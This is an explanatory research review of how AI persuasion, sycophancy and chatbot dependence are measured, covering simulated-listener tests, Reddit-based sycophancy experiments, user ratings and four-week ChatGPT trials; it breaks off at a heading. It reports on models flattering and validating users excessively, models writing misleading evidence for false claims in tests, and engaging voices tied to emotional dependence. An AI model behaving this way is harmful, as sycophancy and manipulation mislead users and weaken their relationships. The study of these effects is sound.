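Most automated persuasion tests involve no people. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine published tests to run them all on the same models. Two of these tests illustrate the most common approaches.

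The Subjective Opinion test uses a *simulated listener*, a simulated user whom the tested model tries to persuade. The listener rates its support for a claim from 1 to 5, exchanges seven messages with the tested model and then rates the claim again. The score is the change divided by the largest possible change in that direction. A listener that moves from 2 to 4 could have moved to 5, so the tested model scores 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. The final score is an average over 100 claims.

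In the Rationale test, the tested model receives two arguments on the same side of a debate and explains why a speaker should use a particular one. An LLM judge then picks the more persuasive of this explanation and one that GPT-4 wrote for the same choice. It compares each pair twice, with the order reversed, because judges can favour whichever text comes first. The score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins, with a tie counting as half a win, so it doesn't measure a change in anyone's opinion, real or simulated.

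The Attempt to Persuade Eval measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) instructed models to argue for 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts to incitement to violence. A simulated user starts with a belief in the statement of between 0 and 20 out of 100 and raises objections. After each message from the tested model, another language model reads the conversation and decides whether that message was an attempt to persuade. In one case, the statement recommended posing as a teenager to exploit children. The tested model replied that police sometimes create fake profiles to catch offenders, and the evaluating model correctly decided that this was not an attempt to persuade.

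Kowal and colleagues report high agreement between the evaluator and human annotators, but only on whether a message attempts to persuade. A measure of propensity requires only that judgment.

### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

Dementaviciute and colleagues ran their nine tests on fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-4.1-mini was the listener in tests that needed one, and GPT-4o was the judge. If the tests all measured one general ability to persuade, they should have ranked the models in roughly the same order.

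The tests ranked the models differently, and seven different models came first on at least one test. One test gave unstable results. Among the other eight, the average rank correlation between two tests was 0.25. Those eight gave consistent rankings when the researchers split each test's items in half, so random error explains little of the disagreement. The agreement came mostly from the smallest models, which usually ranked near the bottom. Among the five most powerful models, which regulators and developers most need to compare, the average correlation was 0.00, though a figure based on only five models is imprecise.

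Refusals caused part of the disagreement. The researchers scored refused attempts as zero, the same as attempts that failed to persuade. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of a game in which it had to trick the listener into saying a codeword, so it came last. When the researchers left out refused and empty attempts, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

Models also avoided tasks without openly refusing. In the False Claim test, a model has to write misleading evidence for a false answer to a factual question, and the score is how often the listener then gives that answer. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the falsehood in 64 percent of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the false answer, the listener accepted it 91 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the median model. If its corrections never misled the listener, its overall score would be about

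0.36 × 0.91 = 33 percent.

A model with the median success rate that complied 88 percent of the time, like the most compliant of the fifteen, would score

0.88 × 0.63 = 55 percent.

The more persuasive model would rank lower because it tried less often. (The 91 percent may overstate its ability if it mainly argued for the falsehoods that were easiest to defend.)

The combined score makes sense for predicting what users will encounter if they ask the released model to deceive someone, but it is misleading as a measure of what the model could do with its safeguards removed. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately from success, and note that developers can measure ability more directly by testing a model before its final safety training.

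How well the tests agree may also depend on the type of task. Five tests that mainly asked for open argument correlated with each other at 0.56 on average, while three that asked for manipulation correlated at 0.03. However, the researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, and none of the differences remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of groupings.

Closer agreement between the tests would not have shown that they predict human persuasion. Subjective Opinion and a test of persuading a simulated person to eat less meat correlated at 0.56, but this fell to −0.01 once the researchers adjusted for the models' general capability, measured with tests of knowledge and instruction-following. The two tests agreed because both ranked more capable models higher. Tests that use the same model as the listener can also have the same errors. If long answers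 persuade GPT-4.1-mini more easily than they persuade people, every test that uses it as the listener will favour models that write at length.

The comparison checked only the Rationale judge against human verdicts. The judge agreed with 77 percent of 211 verdicts (a kappa of 0.62), which suggests that it judges the texts much as people do. Validating the rankings would require measuring how much each model changes people's minds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used a suitable design, randomly assigning participants to talk to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4. Running the nine tests on models from such experiments would show whether any test ranks them in the same order as their measured effects on people, though four models would be too few to settle the question.

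### Predicting real changes of mind

A more direct way to check simulated listeners is to give them arguments that real people have already accepted or rejected. ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta", so the forum records which arguments worked.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies from this forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. The study excluded deltas that came after further discussion, so that each award reflected a single reply. Eight models then played the original poster, reading one reply at a time and judging whether it had changed the poster's view.

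Since half the replies had earned a delta, a coin toss would be wrong 50 percent of the time. GPT-5.5, the best of the models, was wrong 41 percent of the time (kappa 0.18), and GPT-4o-mini was wrong 46 percent of the time (kappa 0.08).

The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted many replies and rejected few good ones. The error rates imply that it reported a change of mind in about 80 percent of cases, compared with about 33 percent for GLM-4.7. A developer who used Gemini as the listener would therefore judge the same arguments to be much more persuasive than one who used GLM-4.7.

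These results don't rule out using simulated listeners. Whether a poster awards a delta depends on mood, patience and private beliefs that may not appear in the post, so a human stranger might also predict it badly. The poster may not have read some of the replies that earned no delta. A simulated listener that predicts individuals poorly could still predict averages well, and a developer comparing two models mainly needs those.

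But the errors were partly systematic, because the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters. Chen and colleagues found that people were more likely to award deltas to replies that introduced new vocabulary, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the wording of the post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. Averaging over thousands of simulated listeners wouldn't remove these biases. A persuader that mostly repeated the listener's terms could get a high score and still be less convincing to people.

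### A listener with explicit probabilities

One response is to build a listener whose beliefs change according to fixed rules. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) starts with data on how people's opinions change during a conversation. Participants debated GPT-5, which always argued against their initial leaning, and they rated their belief again after every message. About half barely changed their minds. Most of the others shifted early and then moved partway back to their original view.

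The researchers then built a simulated listener around a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs connected by probabilities. For example, someone who believes that short videos reduce attention spans is more likely to believe that social media make people stupid. When the listener receives a message, a language model splits it into separate arguments and records which beliefs each one supports or undermines, and how strongly. A mathematical rule then adjusts the probabilities, and a language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

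To see how an argument spreads through the network, suppose that a listener puts the chance that short videos harm attention at 40 percent. It would believe the claim about stupidity with 70 percent probability if they do and 20 percent if they don't. Its belief in the claim is then

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40.

If an argument about attention raises the first figure to 60 percent, belief in the claim becomes

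0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50.

A plain simulated listener has no such rule and simply reports whatever number the language model produces. Moore and colleagues compared both kinds of listener in several ways:

| | Bayesian listener | Plain listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, out of 100 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 80.0 |
| Average error in matching a person's beliefs, from 0 to 1 | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.151 |
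| Extra movement when the persuader only repeats the claim | −0.069 | +0.076 | not measured |

The Bayesian listener's clearest advantage over the plain one is in human-likeness, but those scores came from an LLM judge. GPT-5.4 read 50 conversations of each kind, along with the belief ratings, and rated how human the listener seemed. A listener can seem human and still be persuaded by arguments that wouldn't persuade people.

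The error figures come from the only direct comparison with people's belief changes. The researchers asked 76 participants about a single claim and several related beliefs, before and after they talked to GPT-5. They then matched each simulated listener to people with similar starting beliefs and compared their final beliefs. The Bayesian listener's error was a quarter of a point smaller than the plain listener's on a 100-point scale, which the researchers call a pilot signal rather than a decisive difference. Both simulators did slightly better than using one participant to predict another, but that isn't very impressive because individuals vary, so a simulator that always gives a typical answer will often be closer to a given person than another person is.

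The test in which the persuader only repeated that a claim was true or false shows a serious fault in plain listeners. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition raised the plain listener's belief from 3 percent to 92 percent, while GPT-5's arguments barely changed it. Repetition changed the Bayesian listener's belief less than arguments did. No participants talked to the repetitive persuader, but they would be unlikely to find it more convincing than GPT-5.

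This fault also affects rankings. Moore and colleagues tested each listener with the repetitive persuader and five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The repetitive persuader ranked second of six with the plain listener and last with the Bayesian one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also much less persuasive with the Bayesian listener than with the plain one. The choice of listener can therefore determine which model looks most persuasive. This is a concern for the nine-test comparison, because seven of its tests relied on a plain simulated listener.

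The Bayesian ranking is more plausible, but nobody knows whether it orders the five models correctly, because there are no human results for persuaders other than GPT-5. Every human participant in the study argued with GPT-5. Moore and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether persuaders that do well against a simulator also do well against people.

### A scorer trained on people's opinions

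The *Levers* study did test an automated scorer that way. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations with people to predict how far a conversation would move the person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. If the scorer's predictions were worthless, choosing replies by them should have persuaded people no more than using an ordinary reply.

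With two open-source Llama models, the chosen replies increased the effect on participants' opinions by 2.3 points. The scorer was trained only on conversations with GPT-4o, so some of what it learned also applied to other models' replies. The gain is also causal evidence, unlike a correlation between scores and opinions.

The results were weaker for commercial models. Choosing replies this way made no detectable difference for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in one experiment, and added 0.8 points in another that included newer versions and Grok 3. The researchers suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. The scorer picked between replies from the same model with the same prompt, which is a different task from ranking models. A developer could use the scorer to make a model more persuasive, but would need more evidence before using it to decide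 which of two new models is more persuasive.

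## Flattery, user approval and willingness to repair a conflict

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with what they already think. Someone who asks whether it was wrong to shout at their sister might hear that their anger was understandable, and decide not to apologise. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users excessively, flatter them or validate them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often models do this, which can serve as a proxy, and ran experiments on how it affects people. The paper doesn't test whether a model's score on the proxy predicts how much it affects people.

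### How often models take the user's side

Earlier tests mostly checked whether a model would agree with a claim, such as "Nice is the capital of France." Cheng and colleagues studied *social sycophancy*, which is affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this while contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who thinks they did something wrong that they did what was right for them.

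The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and seven open-weight models. They gave each one 3,027 requests for advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had also answered. GPT-4o, as the judge, labelled each answer by whether it explicitly endorsed the user's action, explicitly declined to, endorsed it only by implication, or was neutral. As Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper, the judge was reliable only on the two explicit labels, so the main measure ignores the other answers:

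action endorsement rate = endorsed ÷ (endorsed + not endorsed).

The rate for human answers was 39 percent. The paper gives the models' average as 48 percent higher, which seems to mean percentage points and would make it about 87 percent. On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models averaged 47 percent.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. They chose only posts where the community had blamed the poster, so the human endorsement rate was zero by design. On average, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. The Decoder describes a post by someone who had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the poster's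 intention to clean up.

These results are good evidence that the models affirmed users more than people did, but the endorsement rate is less suitable for comparing models with each other. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers to requests for advice counted towards this rate. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, one model endorses the user in 300 and declines to endorse them in 100, while another endorses the user in 60 and declines in 20. Both have a rate of 75 percent, but users of the first model receive five times as many endorsements.

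### Three experiments on interpersonal conflict

In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the person in one of four dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum. The community had judged that person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either affirmed the person's actions or agreed with the community. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it.

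In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been. They also rated how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to improve the situation and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged these three ratings into a measure of intention to repair. The table shows the estimated effect of sycophantic replies compared with disapproving ones. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

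| | Imagined conflict, style varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Intention to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
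| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The live experiment is the most realistic of the three, and its effects on belief and repair were the smallest. People probably have firmer views about their own conflicts than about a stranger's. Neither a warmer style nor a human author detectably changed the effect on belief or repair.

Belief in being right is a judgement, and repair and reuse are intentions, so none of the outcomes in the table is behaviour. The closest measure was a message that participants wrote to the other person in the imagined dilemma. In an exploratory analysis, 75 percent of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a sycophantic one. Writing an apology takes more effort than ticking a box, but nobody sent these messages. The researchers also did not follow up the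 real conflicts to see who made peace. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to trust and willingness to return, which do not show that anybody felt distressed without the chatbot.

### From an endorsement rate to a ranking

Models differ in how often they affirm users, and affirmation made people less willing to repair a conflict. These findings alone are not enough to conclude that the most sycophantic model damages the most relationships or does the most harm.

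Models differ in sycophancy, but their ranking can depend on the test. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites differences by model family, model size and the user's language, but warns that they may partly reflect different definitions of sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. A strongly sycophantic version supported both sides of the same conflict in 63 percent of cases and a mildly sycophantic one in 41 percent, but both validated users in 94 percent of replies. When a user claimed to like a piece of work, feedback became more positive in 95 percent of comparisons for the uninstructed model and 90 percent for the strongly sycophantic version, excluding ties. The choice of judge may also matter. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites the concern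 that researchers typically don't check sycophancy judges against human perceptions.

The evidence that affirmation changes users is strong, since the researchers assigned replies at random and found the effect three times. However, they compared affirming replies only with disapproving ones, because people often interpreted neutral replies as affirming. The live experiment therefore can't show whether sycophancy made people feel more in the right or criticism made them feel less so. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from feeling in the right and being willing to repair the conflict, but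 the result suggests that some of the earlier effect may have come from the disapproval.

The instructions changed both how much the replies affirmed users and how often they mentioned the other person's perspective. Sycophantic replies mentioned it less often, which may be partly why people were less willing to make amends. If so, a model that affirmed users but also asked how the other person felt might do less harm than we would expect from its endorsement rate.

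Even if affirmation itself causes the effect, ranking models requires a *dose-response* relationship, which describes how the outcome changes as affirmation increases. The sycophantic version in the live experiment affirmed users about as often as leading commercial models did, but the other was a deliberate opposite. Suppose the two versions had endorsement rates of 90 and 10 percent, and that each extra point made people feel slightly more in the right. Two commercial models 10 points apart would then differ by

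1.03 ÷ 80 × 10 = 0.13 points

on the seven-point scale. Judging by the uncertainty in the live experiment, a trial would need roughly 2,400 people per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this. The relationship may also not be a straight line. If what matters is whether the chatbot criticises users at all, two models that rarely do so could have the same effect despite different scores. A developer also needs the relationship to hold for natural variation between released models, which differ in much more than sycophancy.

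### Experiments with several levels of sycophancy

Naveed and Fain tested their four versions on both benchmarks and people. They assigned 200 participants to one version each for discussions of three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard:

| | Objective | No instructions | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: supported both sides of a conflict | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
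| Benchmark: correct answer after repeated pressure | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Discussions that changed the person's opinion rating | 36% | 38% | 36% | 39% |
| Discussions that lowered the person's confidence | 14% | 4% | 7% | 10% |

The benchmark scores changed steadily from left to right, but the human outcomes did not. Opinion ratings changed about equally often with every version. People lost confidence most often with the objective version and least often with the uninstructed one, although this pattern is uncertain. In a separate study of email writing with 198 people, the quality of the final drafts did not differ detectably. With only about 50 people per version in each study, moderate effects could have gone unnoticed.

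*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) had a much larger sample and studied real choices. Its 1,510 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money or deciding how much to send to a stranger. Most decisions affected what participants earned. Participants first stated which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or neither before making their final choice. Each person experienced all three conditions across the tasks.

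Compared with no chat, talking to the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, even though the chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that AI would push people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think that the chatbot's useful information outweighed its sycophancy. Consistent with this, the chatbot made people more accurate in tasks with correct answers.

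With the more sycophantic version, the 29-point difference rose to 59, and choices were no longer detectably closer together than without a chat. A sycophancy score would have correctly predicted which version would leave people further apart, but it would have been misleading about whether the ordinary chatbot was worse than no chatbot.

The researchers also found that the chatbot brought people together less in tasks where its first response was more supportive of the user's leaning. They then scored the first responses of 54 other models and inferred that models with similar scores would have similar effects. That inference applies a pattern found across tasks to differences between models, and no participants talked to any of the 54 models. One that was as sycophantic as the tested chatbot but gave less useful information might push people apart.

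None of these studies measured human outcomes across a range of released models with different sycophancy scores, so none provides the dose-response evidence needed to rank models by harm. The endorsement rate is still useful for finding excessive affirmation and for checking whether a new version of a model has reduced it. Developers can also look for sycophancy in real conversations to help them choose test prompts. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of such conversations, which found that sycophancy was most common in relationship advice.

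### When users approve of worse advice

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality and trusted them more, even though these replies left them less willing to repair their relationships. Some described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "honest". User ratings were therefore a poor proxy for the effect on conflicts. A developer who relied on them would have chosen the sycophantic version, and training on such ratings could make the problem worse.

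We can't correct for this by treating high ratings as a warning sign. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the objective version lower than the other three for respect and satisfaction, but did not rate the two sycophantic versions detectably higher than the uninstructed one. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the extra sycophancy made the chatbot seem less useful and less enjoyable. People may like moderate affirmation but dislike both criticism and obvious flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that overall sycophancy was not correlated with trust, although one component, excitement, was.

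Ratings can also change without the outcome changing much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the live-chat design with 2,610 people, all of whom used the sycophantic version. The experiment therefore does not retest that version's effect on belief and repair. Some participants saw a banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The strongest warning, which added that this could harm their relationships and well-being, lowered trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.16 standard deviations but left intentions to repair almost unchanged (−0.01, 95 percent confidence interval −0.12 to +0.09). A developer who measured only trust might have concluded that the warning protected people.

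The same warning had a less clear effect on people's belief that they were right. It lowered that belief by 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.20 to +0.02, so it could have affected the belief as much as it affected trust.

### Ratings and expectations

What people hear about a model before using it also affects how they rate it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each use one of six GPT and Claude models to create an image, write a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms. A web page introduced the model beforehand, but for many participants it described a stronger or weaker model from the same family.

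Before starting, people who expected a stronger model than they were getting rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people used, and its description made no detectable difference.

The researchers then examined what predicted changes in each person's ratings during the session, on two rating scales. How far the model had met expectations was a strong predictor, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50, and so were gains in people's confidence about working with the model, at 0.47 and 0.36. The quality of the finished work predicted little, at −0.01 and 0.11. A coefficient of 0.5 means that people one standard deviation higher on the predictor tended to be half a standard deviation higher on the outcome.

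Quality may still affect ratings. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. Measurement error of that size would hide part of any real link between quality and ratings. Expectations and impressions also came from the same person's questionnaire answers, which tends to make them correlate. But the lasting effect of the random descriptions is a good reason to hide a model's name when comparing ratings. Otherwise, an impressive launch could raise a new version's ratings even if the model had not improved.

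### What ratings are good for

Ratings measure satisfaction, which is worth having for its own sake. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who ignored such preferences might build a chatbot that gives sound advice in a way that makes people stop listening. Naveed and Fain instructed their objective version to be respectful, but participants rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version.

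Ratings can also match people's choices. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they wanted the same chatbot again, and participants knew that the researchers might act on their answer. Participants rated the more sycophantic version lower and were somewhat less likely to want it again, although the evidence for the difference in choices was weaker than for the difference in ratings.

Defenders of ratings can also question whether less willingness to repair a conflict is always harmful. In the imagined dilemmas, the Reddit community had at least judged the person to be in the wrong. In the live experiment, nobody independently judged the participants' real conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The disapproving chatbot had instructions to find fault with them anyway, so a user who gave it a low rating may have been right that its advice was bad.

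This objection makes the harm in the live experiment harder to assess, but satisfaction still doesn't measure how good the advice was. Participants heard only from a chatbot with a fixed verdict, and their ratings can't show whether that verdict was fair to the other person.

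## Loneliness and dependence in longitudinal chatbot trials

Two randomised trials, one by Kirk and colleagues, followed people through four weeks of regular chatbot use, long enough for loneliness or dependence to change. In both, researchers also used language models to score how emotional or friendly the chatbot was, so we can compare these automated scores with participants' outcomes.

### Nine conditions and four outcomes

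*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, gave them ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the accounts for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 people who completed the study were each paid $100.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of ChatGPT. One was text only. The other two could speak, and hidden instructions made one more engaging than ChatGPT's usual voice and the other more distant and professional. Some participants also received a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on a treasured memory. Others received a daily practical prompt, such as learning to budget, or no prompt. These combinations made nine conditions, with about 109 people in each.

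Four questionnaires measured the outcomes:

| Outcome | What the questions cover | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feelings such as lacking companionship | 1 to 4 |
| Socialising | How many relatives and friends the person is in touch with and can call on | 0 to 5 |
| Emotional dependence | A felt need for the chatbot | 1 to 5 |
| Problematic use | Compulsive or unhealthy use of the chatbot | 1 to 5 |

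Each score is the average of a person's answers, after the researchers reverse the answers to any question where a higher number means less of what the scale measures. On the loneliness scale, for example, a 4 for being able to find companionship counts as a 1.

The researchers measured loneliness and socialising before the study began, but didn't measure dependence and problematic use until the end of the first week. If one version had made people dependent within a few days, the starting score would already have included that rise, so the change over the study would have understated it.

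### What the researchers assigned and what people chose

In the current version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report that neither the version of ChatGPT nor the type of task participants were assigned had a significant effect on the four outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

The trial could have missed small effects. With about 327 people per version, it had roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. It was still much larger than *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), which had 183 participants. The trial also lost 61 percent of its recruits, which is a weakness because people who became bored or upset with one version may have been more likely to leave.

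*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a companion analysis by many of the same researchers, summarises an earlier set of results that looked more favourable to voice. When the researchers controlled for how long people used ChatGPT, users of both voice versions were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than users of the text version. These comparisons are hard to interpret because people chose how long to use ChatGPT after the researchers had assigned the versions. Suppose an engaging voice leads people who aren't lonely to talk for ten hours over the month, while only very lonely people type for that long. Among ten-hour users, those with the voice would then be less lonely, even if the voice hadn't made anyone less lonely.

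When Phang and colleagues divided participants into ten groups by usage time, the heaviest users socialised significantly less over the trial and showed significant rises in dependence and problematic use. Heavy use may have caused these changes, but people who were becoming lonelier or more dependent for other reasons may also have turned to the chatbot more. Problematic use partly means heavy use, so we would expect the two to correlate. To find out what extra time does, the researchers would have had to assign usage time at random, for example by giving some participants a daily limit.

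On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month than at the start, but they also socialised less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT caused either change.

### Classifiers for emotional cues

Reading millions of private conversations would be slow and intrusive, so Phang and colleagues built 25 automated classifiers, each an LLM judge that looks for one emotional cue. Five check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 look for more specific cues. Twelve check the user's messages for cues such as affection or requests for support, six check the chatbot's messages for cues such as pet names or personal questions, and two check a message together with its reply.

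To save computing time, the researchers ran a specific classifier only if at least one related general classifier had said yes. If the general ones missed a lonely user, the specific ones never saw that conversation. In the trial, a specific classifier labelled each message separately, and one positive label was enough to flag the whole conversation. This makes false alarms more likely in long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of messages, it will flag about

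1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 10 percent

of ten-message conversations that don't contain the cue, and about 39 percent of fifty-message ones. Longer conversations could therefore seem more emotional even if their content were the same. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and ran a separate analysis to adjust for it.

The researchers checked each classifier against a small set of OpenAI's own example conversations. They do not claim high precision for any single conversation and treat the labels as descriptive statistics about how people use ChatGPT. No human read the more than three million conversations in the main analysis, which protected users' privacy but meant that nobody could check the labels against what people had written.

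More than 4,000 ChatGPT users answered a survey about how they saw the chatbot, and the researchers could compare the answers of around 400 of them with the labels. Those who said they considered ChatGPT a friend tended to have more conversations with signs of loneliness or dependence, and they more often expressed affection or sought support. This is reasonable evidence that the labels reflect real differences between users. It is weaker evidence about dependence, because someone can call a chatbot a friend without feeling distressed when it is absent. The respondents had also chosen to answer a pop-up survey, so they may not have been typical.

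The classifiers showed that emotional use varies widely between users. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most triggered a typical classifier rarely or never, but a small number triggered it in more than half of their conversations, a pattern that an average over all users would mostly hide. Most users' rates fell or stayed level over time, but a minority's rose. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in the users' lives had caused the increases.

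### Signs of dependence and causes of dependence

A classifier that is good at finding dependent users may be useless for predicting which version of a chatbot makes people dependent. In the trial, participants who were lonelier at the start tended to have more conversations with emotional cues, so loneliness could explain both the cues and the dependence.

Suppose that lonely users trigger the classifiers in 40 percent of their conversations and end the month with a dependence score of 3, while other users trigger them in 10 percent and end with a score of 1.5. A developer could use the classifiers to find most of the dependent users. Suppose the developer then stops the chatbot from using pet names and asking personal questions, and the rates fall to 20 and 5 percent. If the dependence came from loneliness, the scores would still be 3 and 1.5. The classifiers would still predict which users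 become dependent, but they would lack trial-level surrogacy, because halving their rates did not reduce dependence.

In the trial, the engaging voice triggered the classifiers for the chatbot's messages more often than the neutral voice did. Users' own messages did not show the same pattern, and the four outcomes did not differ significantly between the voices. The researchers made the chatbot's cues more emotional, but they had no clear evidence that this affected users. A small effect remains possible, and a comparison of only two voices doesn't show how other changes would turn out.

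The trial also shows why comparing products using ordinary usage data is risky. When the researchers assigned the versions at random, the chatbot's messages triggered the classifiers most often in the text version. But in an analysis of nearly 400,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations, most of the classifiers found cues three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. People who choose to speak to ChatGPT probably use it for different purposes from people who type. A developer with only the usage data might have concluded that giving people a voice mode makes conversations more emotional.

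Before release, a developer who sends every version the same prepared messages will get the same results from twelve of the specific classifiers, because those twelve classify the user's messages. If a simulated user writes the messages instead, the classifiers will pick up changes in the simulated user's language, which may not match changes in people.

They are better suited to monitoring a released product, where a developer can use them to decide which users to study or offer help to. The developer would still need an experiment to find out whether changing the chatbot would help those users.

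### Turning warmth up and down

Kirk and colleagues controlled the chatbot's behaviour more precisely than the MIT and OpenAI researchers did. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it passes through a series of layers. A *steering vector* is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

steered activations = original activations + strength × steering vector.

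If one activation is 2.0 and the matching entry in the vector is 0.4, a strength of 0.5 changes the activation to 2.2 and a strength of 1 changes it to 2.4. A strength of −1 changes it to 1.6, and a strength of 0 leaves the model unchanged.

To find a vector for relationship-seeking, the researchers used about 16,000 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply sought a relationship with the user, for example by showing emotion or interest, and the other avoided doing so. They trained the vector so that adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the other reply more likely. They then applied it to Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

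Participants could not easily undo this treatment. When simulated users asked a steered model to act more like a close friend or more like a tool, its score for relationship-seeking barely moved. The same requests changed scores by about four points on a ten-point scale in models that had only written instructions. The unsteered model was also easy to change, so participants at strength 0 could have made their chatbot warmer or colder just by asking. The researchers therefore mainly compared the positive strengths with the negative ones.

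In a separate study of how people perceived the vector's effects, 297 participants rated conversations on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend. Their ratings rose linearly with the vector's strength, as did an LLM judge's score. The score therefore reflected a difference that people could see. The modified versions stayed nearly as coherent as the original.

However, the vector also made the model more sycophantic. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37 percent at a vector strength of −1.5 to 89 percent at 1.5, a slightly wider range of strengths than the trial used. Some of the effects on participants may therefore have come from sycophancy rather than warmth.

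### Attachment peaked at half strength

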